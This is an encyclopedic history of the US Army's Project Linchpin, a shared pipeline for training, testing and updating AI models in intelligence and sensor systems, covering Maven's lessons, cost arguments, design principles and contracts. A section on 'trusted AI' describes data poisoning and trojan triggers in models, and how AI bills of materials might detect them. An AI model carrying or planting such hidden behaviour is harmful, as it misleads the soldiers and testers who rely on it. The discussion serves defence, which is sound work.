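# Project Linchpin: the US Army's shared AI pipeline for intelligence and sensor systems

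## Why the Army's sensor office wanted a shared AI pipeline, 2017 to October 2022

Project Linchpin is a US Army effort to build one secure pipeline for training, testing, delivering and updating the AI models in the Army's intelligence and sensor systems. It began in 2022 in the office that buys those systems. Officials there wanted to spare each program manager the cost of building a separate pipeline.

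### The office and what it buys

The Army's sensor office was the Program Executive Office for Intelligence, Electronic Warfare and Sensors (PEO IEW&S), at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The Army has since renamed it. A program executive office (PEO) buys and maintains a family of related systems, and a program executive officer leads it. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU, 2021) defines this officer as the military or civilian official responsible for the largest programs, sensitive classified programs, and any others that a service's acquisition chief thinks need dedicated executive management. Managers under that officer run the individual programs and answer for their cost, schedule and performance.

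PEO IEW&S ran more than 100 programs in a portfolio worth billions of dollars, with over 1,500 soldiers, civilians and contractors (Pollachek, 2020, *PEO IEW&S bids Farwell to BG Collins*). Its purchases ranged from space, air and ground sensors to the software analysts use to go through what the sensors collect. On the 2024 organization chart in Patel and Anderson's *Project Linchpin*, most of the project offices are responsible for a type of equipment: missile defenses for aircraft, aerial sensors, ground sensors, electronic warfare or navigation. Project Manager Intelligence Systems and Analytics (PM IS&A), the office that would run Linchpin, instead bought the systems that process intelligence data and pass it to units, so much of what the other offices' sensors collected went to those systems.

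The most important of those machines was to be TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node. Higgins (2021), in *TITAN Brings Together Systems For Next Generation Intelligence Capabilities*, described it as a mobile ground station that combines data from space, high-altitude, aerial and ground sensors simultaneously and passes likely targets to long-range artillery and other weapons. It was to replace at least three older ground stations and to be the first Army intelligence station with machine learning at its core, able to recognize, identify and locate targets automatically. TITAN was intended to be Linchpin's first user, but it was still being designed when Linchpin began in 2022. Palantir and Raytheon had started competing over the design in January 2021, and no unit received an advanced prototype until December 2024, according to Glidewell (2024), in *1st Multi-Domain Task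 Force (MDTF) Adopts TITAN*.

Linchpin's backers used the term "program of record" from the start. DAU's main definition is a program as recorded in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan, or in later approved program documents. The term may also mean a program that has passed formal initiation, when it must have funding planned for the whole period, typically five years. Work at an earlier stage usually has money for that stage only, and a pilot or experiment can end when its sponsor moves on. In Defense One's *Inside the US Army’s Plan To Simplify AI For Intel Systems* (2023), Colonel Chris Anderson, who headed PM IS&A, said that a good idea attracts some initial money and support, but then people rotate out, priorities change, and without a program of record the idea "tends to go away". Acquisition staff call this gap between early funding and a program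 of record the valley of death. Steady funding was a large part of what Linchpin's founders wanted, whether or not Linchpin ever met the definition.

### Lessons from Project Maven

The Linchpin staff had learned much of what they knew about military AI on Project Maven. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Maven's first task was to provide software that could find and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State.

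Work put the Maven team under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, gave it a project office there, and had it report directly to him. The military services had seats on a steering group. DefenseScoop's *Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path toward integrating AI*, the fullest press account of Linchpin's origins, wrongly calls Maven "Air Force-led". The label may come from Maven's director, Jack Shanahan, who was an Air Force lieutenant general. Drew Cukor, who led the team day to day, was a Marine colonel, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted.

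Maven began because the services were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. By 2018 officials were comparing the video that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, took in each year to 325,000 feature films, according to C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). Cukor hoped that software to flag objects of interest might eventually let one analyst do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

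The harder lessons came from trying to field the software, as Shanahan explained in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's AI Problem Is 'Dirty' Data* (2019). The team nominally had tens of thousands of hours of real mission video, but much of it was on tapes that staff had to collect by hand, and the military routinely discarded old footage. Civilian image libraries were no substitute, because a model trained on clean pictures failed in smoke, haze and cloud. People then had to label tens of thousands of images, possibly millions, so that the model could learn to tell a camel from a pickup truck. Only US nationals with security clearances could do that work, and Maven never got enough of them from inside the government, so it had to hire contractors.

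Models still needed work after they were deployed. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd told a conference covered by C4ISRNET that staff retrained the team's first deployed algorithm six times in five days in Africa. The team had put a "train AI" button on the analyst's screen. If the model mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed the button to save the video frames before and after the mistake. Labelers then corrected the frames, developers retrained the model, and the new version went back to the field, sometimes within a day. Shanahan estimated that users would become cynical about even a decent model if it went six months without an update. Deployed models lose accuracy when they process data unlike their training data, a problem known as model drift.

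PM IS&A saw Maven as proof that the technology could help analysts, but also as a warning about how to fund it. Anderson told Defense One that his office had followed Maven for years and had seen that it was expensive, took a great many people, and had still not become a program of record by the spring of 2023. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was then planning to make it one by October of that year.

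The idea of sharing the burden also predated 2022. On 27 June 2018 Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to give the whole department common standards, tools and data, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). *Pipeline as a Product* (Bono and Patel, 2023) dates the center to 2016, before Maven. But Jack Shanahan, the center's first director, confirmed the 2018 date to the Senate in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019) and added that the center's approach drew directly on Maven. The mistake may go back to October 2016, when an advisory board first recommended a central AI organization for the department, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The 2022 effort was new in a narrower way, because a buying office wanted to pool the work for its own programs and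 secure a lasting budget for it.

### Bharat Patel and the affordability argument

Bharat Patel, a civilian engineer with a computer science degree from Rutgers, made that case. He began his career at the headquarters of PEO IEW&S, where he identified gaps in the office's technology and made long-range plans to fill them. He then moved to PM IS&A to run its studies, pilots and prototypes. According to his official biography in PEO IEW&S's *Project Linchpin Delivering Trusted AI* (2023), he led the ground station work that informed TITAN and was the Army's technical lead in support of Maven, where he helped arrange independent tests of video models before deploying them in operations. Official biographies tend to be generous, but the two assignments gave him unusual knowledge of both what Maven's models required and what the Army's next ground station would need. His co-author Nick Bono, an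 Army major, had also worked on both Maven and TITAN.

Patel's argument to DefenseScoop began with the requirements officials were writing for new systems after Maven, as the Army modernized its sensors. These requirements specified or implied machine learning, but many were vague. Anderson complained to Defense One that most just called for using AI to speed up the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) or to reduce the mental load on soldiers. Somebody would still have to supply the models to meet them.

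To supply a model, a program needs tools to collect and label data, computing power for training, testers, and people to monitor the model in use and retrain it when it drifts. The industry calls this a machine learning operations pipeline, and Patel's experience on Maven was relevant here. The pipeline is a continuing expense because retraining goes on for as long as the model is in service. Money, high-powered computers and AI engineers were all scarce. Bono and Patel warned that if every program office built its own pipeline, the Army would bid against itself for the same few engineers and pay several times for much the same development environment.

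Patel therefore told his project manager that it was "pretty much unaffordable" for each program manager to do this separately. He wanted all of them to share one pipeline and to share models. His example was synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes gathered by a moving sensor. Once TITAN had a model that could find objects in these pictures, he saw no reason for the manager of an airborne radar to hire a company to build another, because Linchpin could adjust the first one. He wanted to start with TITAN because it would receive data from space, air and ground, which the team could use to build models for other programs too.

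As an invented example, suppose five programs each pay 10 for a pipeline and 4 for a model, for a total of 70. If they instead share one pipeline and one model, and each pays 2 to adapt the model to its own sensor, the total is 10 plus 4 plus 10, or 24. Of the 46 saved, 40 comes from not building four extra pipelines and only 6 from sharing the model.

The case for sharing models is weaker than the case for sharing a pipeline. Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that Maven's engineers had tried training a model on ordinary camera images and running it on infrared, and it did not work. Mark Kitz, the program executive officer above Patel, acknowledged in AFCEA's *Project Linchpin Aims to Be the Keystone for Army Artificial Intelligence* that no one model would fit all of the office's data and that the Army would need many. In the invented case, five separate models on a shared pipeline would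 cost 30, still far below 70. The saving depends more on what the pipeline costs. One that has to handle radar, video and radio signals, at several levels of secrecy, will cost more than one built for a single sensor. If it cost 50 instead of 10, and every program still needed its own model, the total would be 70 again, with no saving.

The comparison also assumes that all five programs would have built pipelines. The Army had written the requirements so loosely that some managers might have done very little. If only two of the five had gone ahead, they would have spent 28 between them, barely more than the 24 for the shared version. There would still be a good reason to share, because three more programs would get a working model, but the savings would be small.

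No published Army comparison of the costs of separate and shared pipelines has come to light, so the actual difference is unknown. Anderson, too, thought separate pipelines would be "prohibitively expensive in both dollars and people", but in the same Defense One interview, ten months into the effort, he said his team was still working out the business case and that the cost of models over time was hard to estimate. The claim that separate pipelines were unaffordable was a plausible judgment by people who had seen Maven's costs, and the Army acted on it before anyone had published a figure.

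### July to October 2022

According to his official biography, Patel started the effort in July 2022. He told DefenseScoop that he made his case to the PEO in August and briefed Young Bang in September. Bang was then the principal deputy assistant secretary of the Army for acquisition, logistics and technology, the second-ranking official in Army acquisition. By October, Patel said, the Army had announced that it would set up Linchpin as a program of record.

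Kitz became the program executive officer on 26 May 2021, according to *The PEO for IEW&S, Brig. Gen. Mike Sloane, closes out 29-year career* (Pollachek, 2021). He held the post until he moved to the Army's tactical communications office on 29 June 2023 (U.S. Army, 2023).

Other officials gave slightly different accounts. Anderson dated the idea to August and said his office formally received responsibility for it in November. Laurence Mixon, a senior civilian at PEO IEW&S, gave more of the credit to Bang, who had come to the Army from industry and was pressing it to use more AI. In AFCEA's *Army Pursues Sensor-Related Artificial Intelligence Effort*, Mixon traced Linchpin to Bang's conversations with Kitz and the staff at Aberdeen, and to an earlier AI project with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. He said the "epiphany" was that the Army could reuse its algorithms if it separated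 them from the surrounding software. These accounts are compatible, since a staff engineer with a cost argument and a senior official already looking for AI projects could easily have connected that summer.

The Army announced its plan for Linchpin in October 2022, months before Bono and Patel's article appeared in March 2023 and the long press interviews followed that spring. On 17 November 2022, Mixon told a conference in San Antonio that the office was still scoping Linchpin's requirements. Five days later, PM IS&A told companies that it would soon ask them for information and invited them to one-on-one talks in January, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army issues Project Linchpin notice* (2022).

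## What the pipeline was meant to do

When PM IS&A first approached companies in November 2022, it had a concept but no design. By the time of Patel's briefing, which CSIAC's *The Digital Ecosystem and Project Linchpin* dates to 28 May 2024, the office had drawn the pipeline as a loop. Sensor data goes in, and a working model comes out and runs on an Army system. Data from that system then goes back to the beginning to improve the next version.

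### From raw data to a working model

The loop starts with what Patel and Anderson call data holdings, a secure government store for data from many kinds of sensors, such as radar images, drone video and radio signals. Developers draw examples from this store. The Army did not have one in 2023. It was planning a "data mesh", a set of common standards that would let offices find and exchange each other's data. Until the mesh was ready, Patel told DefenseScoop, collection teams would visit each program manager and gather data by hand. Somebody would have to search many hours of video for the small part a model might need. The Army released the first version of its data standards in spring 2024, according to Breaking Defense.

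In the labeling stage, people or software mark what each example contains, such as by drawing a box around a vehicle in an image and adding the word "tank". Patel and Anderson wanted trusted labelers, tools to automate some of the work, and synthetic data, meaning artificial examples. Anderson told Defense One that synthetic data could save money and avoid exposing classified material, but that people generally thought it inferior to real data. By the time of the briefing, a partnership with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had produced more than a million labels.

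Training turns the labeled examples into a model. Patel and Anderson planned to do this in secure computing environments, partly in the cloud, at several levels of classification. Anderson's office held petabytes of intelligence data, but many of the developers he wanted to attract had no security clearance. He imagined a graduate student who had built an algorithm on public map images and could try it on classified ones without the data leaking. He called this a hard problem and had no solution in 2023.

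The trained model then goes to verification and validation. Verification checks whether it performs as specified, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. Testers measure its accuracy, try it with the screens and controls that soldiers will use, and look for signs of tampering. They then report the results and judge whether the model is ready. The choice of test data matters a great deal, because a good score on European images would be little evidence that a model works in the Pacific. Patel warned in DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024) that nobody should expect a model built for Europe to work immediately in the Pacific, where even the trees are different.

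In deployment, software sends the approved model over cloud and battlefield networks to a ground station, an aircraft or a ground sensor. There, a program called an inference engine applies the model to new data and produces results such as "possible tank" and a location. The results go to soldiers, and some also go back into the pipeline with the sensor data they were based on, so that staff can monitor and retrain the model.

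Bono and Patel promised that soldiers could see the AI's status and performance at every step, as on a car's dashboard. Soldiers could comment on how well a model was working, for instance by reporting that it kept mistaking burnt-out trucks for tanks, and could help define what new models should do. Neither the article nor the briefing specifies what the dashboard would display, so it is hard to judge how much a soldier could have learned from it.

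### An example of drift

Monitoring is harder than it looks in the diagram. In an invented example, a unit collects 10,000 images, 20 of which show tanks. Its model finds 90% of the tanks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. That gives 18 hits, 2 misses and about 100 false alarms, so an analyst has about 118 images to check instead of 10,000. The enemy then covers its tanks with a new kind of camouflage, and the model finds only 60% of them. It now has 12 hits and 8 misses, still with about 100 false alarms.

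The analyst would barely notice, because the number of alerts has only fallen from 118 to 112, which could just as well mean that a few tanks have left the area. A soldier can see false alarms on the screen and report them, but missed tanks don't appear there. To find them, monitoring staff would have to look through the almost 9,900 images the model had not flagged. A random sample of 500 of these would contain, on average, fewer than 0.5 missed tanks.

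Comparing data from different sensors would be a better check. If radar or intercepted radio signals pointed to tanks where the image model had found none, staff would know where to look. TITAN was meant to receive several kinds of data anyway. Software can also flag images that look unlike the training data. R-DEX Systems was a finalist in a 2024 Army prize competition for Linchpin with a tool of this kind (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024, *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy*). Testing before deployment would have caught the problem only if the testers already had pictures of the new camouflage.

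Once staff have found some of the missed tanks, the other stages can repair the model. The images go into the data holdings, labelers mark the tanks, and developers retrain the model. Testers then have to check how well the new model finds tanks with and without camouflage, and how often it raises false alarms. If it again found 18 tanks but raised false alarms on 3% of the other images, an analyst would have to pick those 18 out of more than 300 alerts. If the new model passes, the deployment stage sends it out to replace the old one.

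### Separating AI from software

This kind of repair depends on the Army being able to access the model and its data. Bono and Patel complained that contractors often built military AI systems as a "full stack" of hardware, software and AI. The Army then cannot easily buy a better model from a competitor, and outside testers cannot easily examine the model by itself, because only the original contractor knows how the model connects to everything else. Bang made a similar complaint about data in Breaking Defense's *The Army wants to use AI BOMs to 'catch up' to China* (2023). He said separate stacks might be efficient for each system, but they locked data in, and staff had to "perform miracles" to get it out.

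The office's answer was to decouple AI from software by treating the model as a separate part with standard connections to the system around it. In 2023, PEO IEW&S described Linchpin as the Army's strategy for doing this. Anderson also wanted to split the pipeline into separate contracts for labeling, training and testing. Companies could then compete for the part they did best, and one company could test a model that another had built.

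This arrangement would make it easier to reuse a model, as in Patel's plan to adapt TITAN's radar model for an aircraft. Developers could keep much of what the model had learned and retrain it on images from the aircraft's radar, which might have a different resolution and view the ground from a different angle. They might also have to shrink the model to run on a smaller computer, and they would have to test it again. The aircraft could then identify objects itself, which Patel expected to be much faster than sending the data to TITAN first. If TITAN's contractor had built the model into its software, the Army would have needed that contractor's help at every step.

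The Army summed up its design principles as TORC: traceability, observability and orchestration, replaceability, and automated consumption. Orchestration was added later. According to the announcement of the first TORC research contract in Breaking Defense, the purpose was to protect the integrity of models and data, keep data open, and build systems from modular parts. Bang did not explain in detail in August 2023 how the principles would work, but the terms have fairly settled meanings in software engineering.

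Traceability means being able to follow a model back to its data, labels and code. If the Army discovered that someone had tampered with a set of images, it could look up every model trained on them and every unit using those models. Observability means being able to tell from outside how a model is behaving, for example that it is flagging far fewer vehicles than it did last week. Orchestration means coordinating the stages automatically, such as sending newly labeled images to training and then the retrained model to testing.

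Replaceability would let TITAN switch from one company's tank detector to another's without anyone rewriting its other software. Automated consumption would let a system take in data or a new model through a standard interface, so an aircraft could load an updated radar model without an engineer converting files by hand. Red Hat, a software company, agreed to research such interfaces with the Army Research Laboratory. The company promoted them as a way to avoid depending on a single vendor, though it sells products for this sort of system.

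### Poisoned data, trojans and the bill of materials

Linchpin's slogan was "trusted AI", which in practice meant knowing where a model came from, whether anyone had tampered with it, and how well it worked. Besides camouflage, Bono and Patel worried about poisoned data and trojans. An attacker could poison a training set by labeling pictures of tanks as trucks, so that the model learned the mistake. A trojan is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. For example, a model might detect tanks reliably except when they had a certain symbol painted on them. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this unless the test images included the symbol.

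Bang argued that such attacks were easier to prevent if the Army developed AI in an environment it controlled. But he also thought that industry would build better algorithms than the Army, and he wanted to bring them in. A commercial model could already contain a trojan, and retraining the model on Army data would not necessarily remove it.

In 2023, Bang proposed an AI bill of materials for models from outside. It would extend the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components to help buyers find known weaknesses. According to *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, the Army's version would have covered the software used to build and validate the model; the model's design, training data, settings and intended use; and the history of the data. Trail of Bits, which later entered a Linchpin prize competition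 with a tool for producing these lists, supported the idea but pointed out its limits. A list could not show whether an attacker had controlled the order in which a model received its training data, which is one way to poison a model. The Army's version also left out hardware, and there was no good database of AI weaknesses to compare the lists with.

Companies also objected because they had spent heavily on their algorithms and feared that a customer could use the details to copy them or let a competitor see them, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials*. Bang insisted that the Army wanted to understand security risks and did not intend to reverse engineer anything. He still called the bills of materials "critical" in August 2023, but by April 2024 he had dropped the plan in favor of a summary card, which he compared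 to a baseball card, with a few statistics about the algorithm and its intended use.

The Army still required bills of materials for ordinary software in most new contracts, with an exception for cloud services, under a memo of 16 August 2024, according to Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024). Bang also promised a policy on bills of materials for data in fiscal 2025, but it is unclear whether the Army issued one. The summary card was a real concession because a software list can reveal a vulnerable code library but gives no history of the training images, where a trojan or poisoned data could be hidden.

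The idea later came back in Washington. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days to produce a security policy for AI that covered model tampering and attacks through suppliers. An AI bill of materials was still only a proposal when *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) recommended a standard one with seven parts, including the results of simulated attacks. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), proposed in June 2026 by a House member from Oregon, went further. It would bar defense contracts for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor supplied a list covering software, data and hardware. That is more than the Army asked for in 2023, when companies already found its request too intrusive.

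Alongside the summary card, Bang's staff worked on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to speed up the adoption of outside algorithms, and in Breaking Defense (2024) he invited companies to sell the Army tools for the work. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) describes the resulting AI Layered Defense Framework, which Swanson's office was still building that December. Program managers would use it to assess their own systems. Every system would get basic protections (layer 1), systems with strategic value for a smaller group of users would get more (layer 2), and systems the Army could not allow anyone to compromise would get the strongest available (layer 3). The protections would vary because each one takes time and money, and a tool for finding a place to eat should not have the same controls as one for finding targets.

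Swanson, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, defined risk as the chance of failing to achieve an objective, and said that some potential for harm or injury had to be tolerated. Bono and Patel had included civilian deaths from a false positive among the worst possible outcomes. A program manager who followed Swanson's definition strictly could give that danger too little weight, unless avoiding civilian deaths was a stated objective of the mission.

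By August 2026 every application entering Next Generation Command and Control, the program that absorbed Linchpin, had to go through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Code scans help catch flawed software, but they would normally miss a trojan hidden in the numbers a model has learned.

### Doubts about the design

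Some of the doubts came from inside the program. Kitz told AFCEA in May 2023 that the first prototypes had used very clean data, but data from the office's own systems would be very "dirty". He expected the office's many models to perform very differently from one data set to another. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that Linchpin's ambition made him "nervous" and that its first version could not resolve every question.

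Outsiders still had similar concerns in November 2025, when European Security & Defence asked several about Linchpin. Alan Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, said that Army sensor data had historically been siloed, unlabeled or dirty. He added that the Army had too few AI specialists and depended heavily on contractors. The collection teams and data standards were meant to address the data problems, and the Army created Linchpin partly to pool its scarce specialists. Shark was commenting on the Army in general and offered no evidence about Linchpin's own data, so his remarks don't show whether the project had made progress.

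Sek Chai gave the magazine the fullest defense. He argued that common standards let more companies offer models and let the Army choose the best for each task. Companies could develop most of a model in advance and would need secure facilities only for the work with classified data. Chai had a commercial interest, as co-founder and chief technology officer of Latent AI, which sells technology of this kind and won both a Linchpin prize and an Army contract. He is probably right that general training can happen outside secure facilities. But Maven's models had failed when they went from clean pictures to smoke and haze, and the work with classified data would have to fix that problem.

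Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, doubted that modular design would prevent failures caused by joining the modules. Suppose a radar model reports a possible launcher with 60% confidence, and the next program treats anything above 50% as confirmed. Each could pass its own test, but together they would turn a weak guess into a target. The testing stage described in the briefing focuses on models and their user interfaces, so somebody would also have to test the complete system.

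Reddie also asked when human oversight would be necessary and in what form. Anderson had told Defense One that there would always be a human in the loop, with AI filtering out "the stuff that doesn't matter". A person can reject false alarms but is much less able to catch what the AI misses. In the camouflage example, the analyst could check all 112 alerts carefully and still never see the eight tanks the AI missed. A May 2026 proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon set requirements for human involvement, testing and rapid rechecking of AI that influences decisions to use force.

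Bradley Boyd, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, had no direct experience of Linchpin but approved of its attention to infrastructure. He warned that an enemy will change how its equipment looks, and that military networks are too weak to send new models quickly to systems in the field. Linchpin could therefore train a replacement model overnight and still be unable to deliver it. In the invented example, the old model would miss six more tanks per 10,000 images than it did before the camouflage until the unit received the update.

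Approval could take even longer. Courtney, who mistakenly places Linchpin under Army Futures Command, found that the services routinely take three to six months or more to authorize software for their networks. The Army also requires a separate assessment for each setting, so approval for an office network does not carry over to a device in the field. Approvals could not keep up with Maven's six retrainings in five days unless officials approved the update method in advance.

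Alex Miller, then the science and technology adviser to the Army's vice chief of staff, drew a different conclusion from how quickly models go out of date. At the 2023 conference where Kitz spoke, he said the Army saw models as "disposable" and hoped to "rip and replace" them without committing to one company's algorithm. Anderson agreed. He had talked to about 100 companies and found none with a solution for every kind of intelligence data. This approach makes sense if the Army keeps the labeled data, tests and interfaces, which stay useful after a model is replaced. But each new model also needs testing and approval, and if those take months, treating models as disposable won't make them much easier to replace.

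## Officials, contracts and the "first program of record" label, 2023 to 2024

At the start of 2023, Linchpin had no contracts, no approved requirements and no separate line in the Army's budget. Over the next two years, its backers promoted it widely to companies and the press, but the formal steps came slowly.

### What its backers wanted

In their March 2023 article, Patel and Bono argued for a separate, government-owned program. Bono coordinated intelligence systems, including Linchpin, for the Army's acquisition headquarters. Both expected the program to help small companies that had good technology but no secure facility to work in and no realistic military data to test it on. They admitted it was "not yet clear" whether the money for such tools would be large and lasting enough.

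As project manager, Anderson had to secure that money. He told Defense One that he expected Linchpin to be a formal program of record by fiscal 2026, with its own office under a lieutenant colonel. Kitz, his superior, wanted to keep the early version small. Breaking Defense's *Army charts path ahead for Project Linchpin AI/ML initiative* reports that he told companies Linchpin would not be the pipeline "for all of Army datasets" in fiscal 2024, and that the Army would "get a lot of it wrong up front". He still thought the Army could not afford AI any other way.

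Bang told AFCEA that the pipeline could expand to serve the whole Army. Anderson told Defense One that same week that the acquisition headquarters instead wanted Linchpin to be a model that other program executive offices could adapt to their own data, and that it would not do "everything for everyone". Separate versions would bring back the expense Patel had wanted to avoid, but a single pipeline for the whole Army would have to handle data from aircraft maintenance, logistics and many other areas that PM IS&A knew little about.

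By the end of 2024 the Army had adopted Bang's version, at least officially. *PEO Enterprise hot technology of 2025* (Christ, 2024) described Linchpin as the acquisition headquarters' flagship program, which would provide AI services to every Army program of record. The headquarters planned to expand it between fiscal 2026 and 2030.

Brigadier General Ed Barker replaced Kitz as program executive officer in June 2023, according to C4ISRNET's *Four questions for Ed Barker, Army’s new electronic warfare executive*. Some accounts say April, probably because the Pentagon announced his selection on 24 April. The office expected the handover "sometime this summer", according to C4ISRNET's *Barker to head US Army electronic warfare office, succeeding Kitz* (2023). Kitz was still speaking as its head in late May and moved to his next post on 29 June. Barker had been the deputy since July 2021, so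 he already knew the project. He told Breaking Defense in August that the Army would use several vendors for Linchpin, as Kitz and Anderson had planned.

### The Philadelphia briefing

On 24 May 2023, Anderson, Kitz, Bang and Miller presented their plans at a conference in Philadelphia attended by about 1,200 people from industry and the Army. Anderson said the Army would release draft specifications in June or July, hold an industry day in late summer or fall, and ask for white papers by October. In November, senior leaders would decide how to proceed, and the first major contract would follow in March or April 2024. The Army expected to use its other transaction authority for that contract, which lets it buy prototypes without following most of the usual contracting rules.

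The officials wanted what they called continuous competition among the companies supplying each part of the pipeline. Bang told the audience he would kick out any vendor that claimed to do everything. AFCEA reported that the officials were working with Douglas Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, on contract language that favored small businesses. Anderson's office was also one of five offices testing contract terms that encouraged companies to form their own partnerships.

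Under this plan, the Army would have to make parts from many companies, any of which might be replaced, fit together, or hire someone else to do it. A contractor that builds a whole system does that job itself. Yet Bang told the same conference that the Army did not have enough people who understood machine learning. Small companies might also spend heavily on security approvals for a contract they could soon lose, and Anderson could not yet tell them what the work would be worth.

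Linchpin also lacked a requirements document. The Army normally approves one, stating what users need, before it starts a program. "There are no standalone requirements documents for AI and machine learning in the Army," Anderson said. Requirements for AI existed only as passages in the documents for TITAN and other systems. The Army could use those passages to justify buying a model for TITAN, but not easily to justify a pipeline that would serve many programs, so Linchpin needed its own document.

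### Contracts and competitions

The office spent much of this period asking companies questions. On 24 March 2023 it issued a request for information about the design principles that later became TORC. Companies had two weeks to send up to seven pages, and the request would not lead to any award, according to the U.S. Army's *PM IS&A* (2023). The office issued two more requests on 30 October, about computer vision and the AI bill of materials, according to Breaking Defense (2023). By April 2024 Patel's team had met individually with more than 250 companies, up from about 100 a year earlier, DefenseScoop reported.

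The Army awarded the first contracts on 27 September 2023. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting and technology contractor, and Red Hat together received up to $2 million for six months of research on TORC, with options for up to five more years. The Army used a broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards contracts for first AI program of record* (2023). The awards matched Anderson's prediction of a few small contracts that summer, but they were much too small to build the pipeline.

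There is no known announcement of the major contract planned for March or April 2024. In December 2023 Anderson told Inside Defense that much of the next year would go to "standing up the Linchpin capability", including collecting and labeling data. On 22 April 2024 Patel told DefenseScoop that his team was "just collecting AI use cases" and was still working out with TITAN's staff and future users how to deploy models on it. In June the office issued another request for information, the U.S. Army's *Project Linchpin Radio Frequency EW Capabilities Request For Information (RFI)* (2024), so it was still researching the market for electronic warfare models after the planned contract date.

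The awards the Army announced in 2024 went mainly to small businesses, through a research program with a budget of more than $350 million a year. Volkwine and Lusher reported that in fiscal 2024 this program invested nearly $10 million in five companies with Linchpin-aligned work. The U.S. Army's *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* counts only two awards that directly supported Linchpin that year, with 16 more planned for fiscal 2025. Volkwine and Lusher may have used a looser definition.

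Matt Willis, who directed the small-business program, said in April 2024 that it had about $115 million in active AI projects, aligned "for the most part" with Linchpin, according to AFCEA's *Army Officials Plan to Reduce Cyber Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. That total is a poor measure of the project's size, because it could include companies whose work might someday be useful to Linchpin but who had no agreement to supply it. Willis also predicted that the program might spend $150 million or more on AI in fiscal 2025. By October the estimate was $114 million, of which $45 million was for Linchpin. Even that would have been a large increase, but it is unclear how much the Army finally awarded.

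Prize competitions brought in more small companies. Latent AI and Enveil won the Linchpin category of a competition that began in spring 2023. Each received $40,000 and the chance to seek a research contract worth up to $2 million. Enveil sells tools for using sensitive data without exposing it, which was relevant to Anderson's problem of how to let developers without clearances work on classified images.

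The Army opened another competition in December 2023 for defenses against attacks on AI, and a third in March 2024 for managing risks, testing AI pipelines and analyzing the battlefield. The third competition attracted more than 200 applications. The Army chose 16 teams, gave each $10,000, and invited 12 to a final in October, according to the U.S. Army's *xTech Scalable AI 2 Competition*.

The Army therefore acted on its stated preference for small firms, but they did not replace the big contractors. In the 2023 competition, Latent AI partnered with Booz Allen, and Enveil partnered with RTX, Raytheon's parent company. Booz Allen also held one of the TORC research awards and employed Volkwine and Lusher, who worked under contract for the Army office that ran the prizes. Their article is useful for amounts and dates, but it is not an independent assessment of whether the competitions worked.

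### Was it a program of record?

Officials and reporters were calling Linchpin a program of record long before it could have met the usual criteria. In March 2023 Bono and Patel wrote more carefully that it put the Army and the Defense Department "on a path toward the first program of record" for delivering AI. That spring DefenseScoop was already calling it the Army's first program of record to provide an AI pipeline. By September the same outlet had shortened this to the Army's "first AI program of record", a much broader claim.

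The Army's own publicity was also inconsistent. A slide in the 2024 briefing by Patel and Anderson called Linchpin the "Army's first AI focused program of record", and Patel's speaker biography in IDGA's *Bharat Patel* also used the label. But the same slide listed "program initiation" among the plans for that fiscal year, and CSIAC's notice for the webinar called Linchpin a "pre-program activity" that would define the approach for a future program management office. When PM IS&A won an Army award in January 2025, Glidewell (2025), in *PM Intelligence Systems & Analytics wins prestigious AAE award*, wrote only that it had started "the first Army program focused on Artificial Intelligence", a claim much easier to defend without the words "of record".

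The briefing also gave Linchpin's actual status, which was the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Defense Department's procedure for buying software. Linchpin had entered that phase on 1 November 2023, roughly when Anderson had expected a decision from senior leaders. During planning, an office works out what users need, how to buy and test the software, and what it will cost. The office needs approved requirements and an acquisition strategy before starting the execution phase, when developers build the software and deliver it in frequent updates.

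Linchpin's requirements document was still a draft, which the office planned to send out for comment across the Army by May 2024. A year earlier, Anderson had complained that no such document existed. The draft was progress on the hardest part of his job, but it still needed approval. No known public record shows that the Army later approved the document or let Linchpin enter the execution phase, though it may have done so without an announcement, as it doesn't publicize every such decision.

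### The budget

Under DAU's main definition, a program of record needs a place in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. The fiscal 2024 budget mentioned Linchpin only as part of TITAN. According to DefenseScoop, one reason it gave for increasing TITAN's funding was that TITAN would begin developing AI platforms, "i.e., Project Linchpin". Linchpin thus had some funding, but it depended on TITAN's budget.

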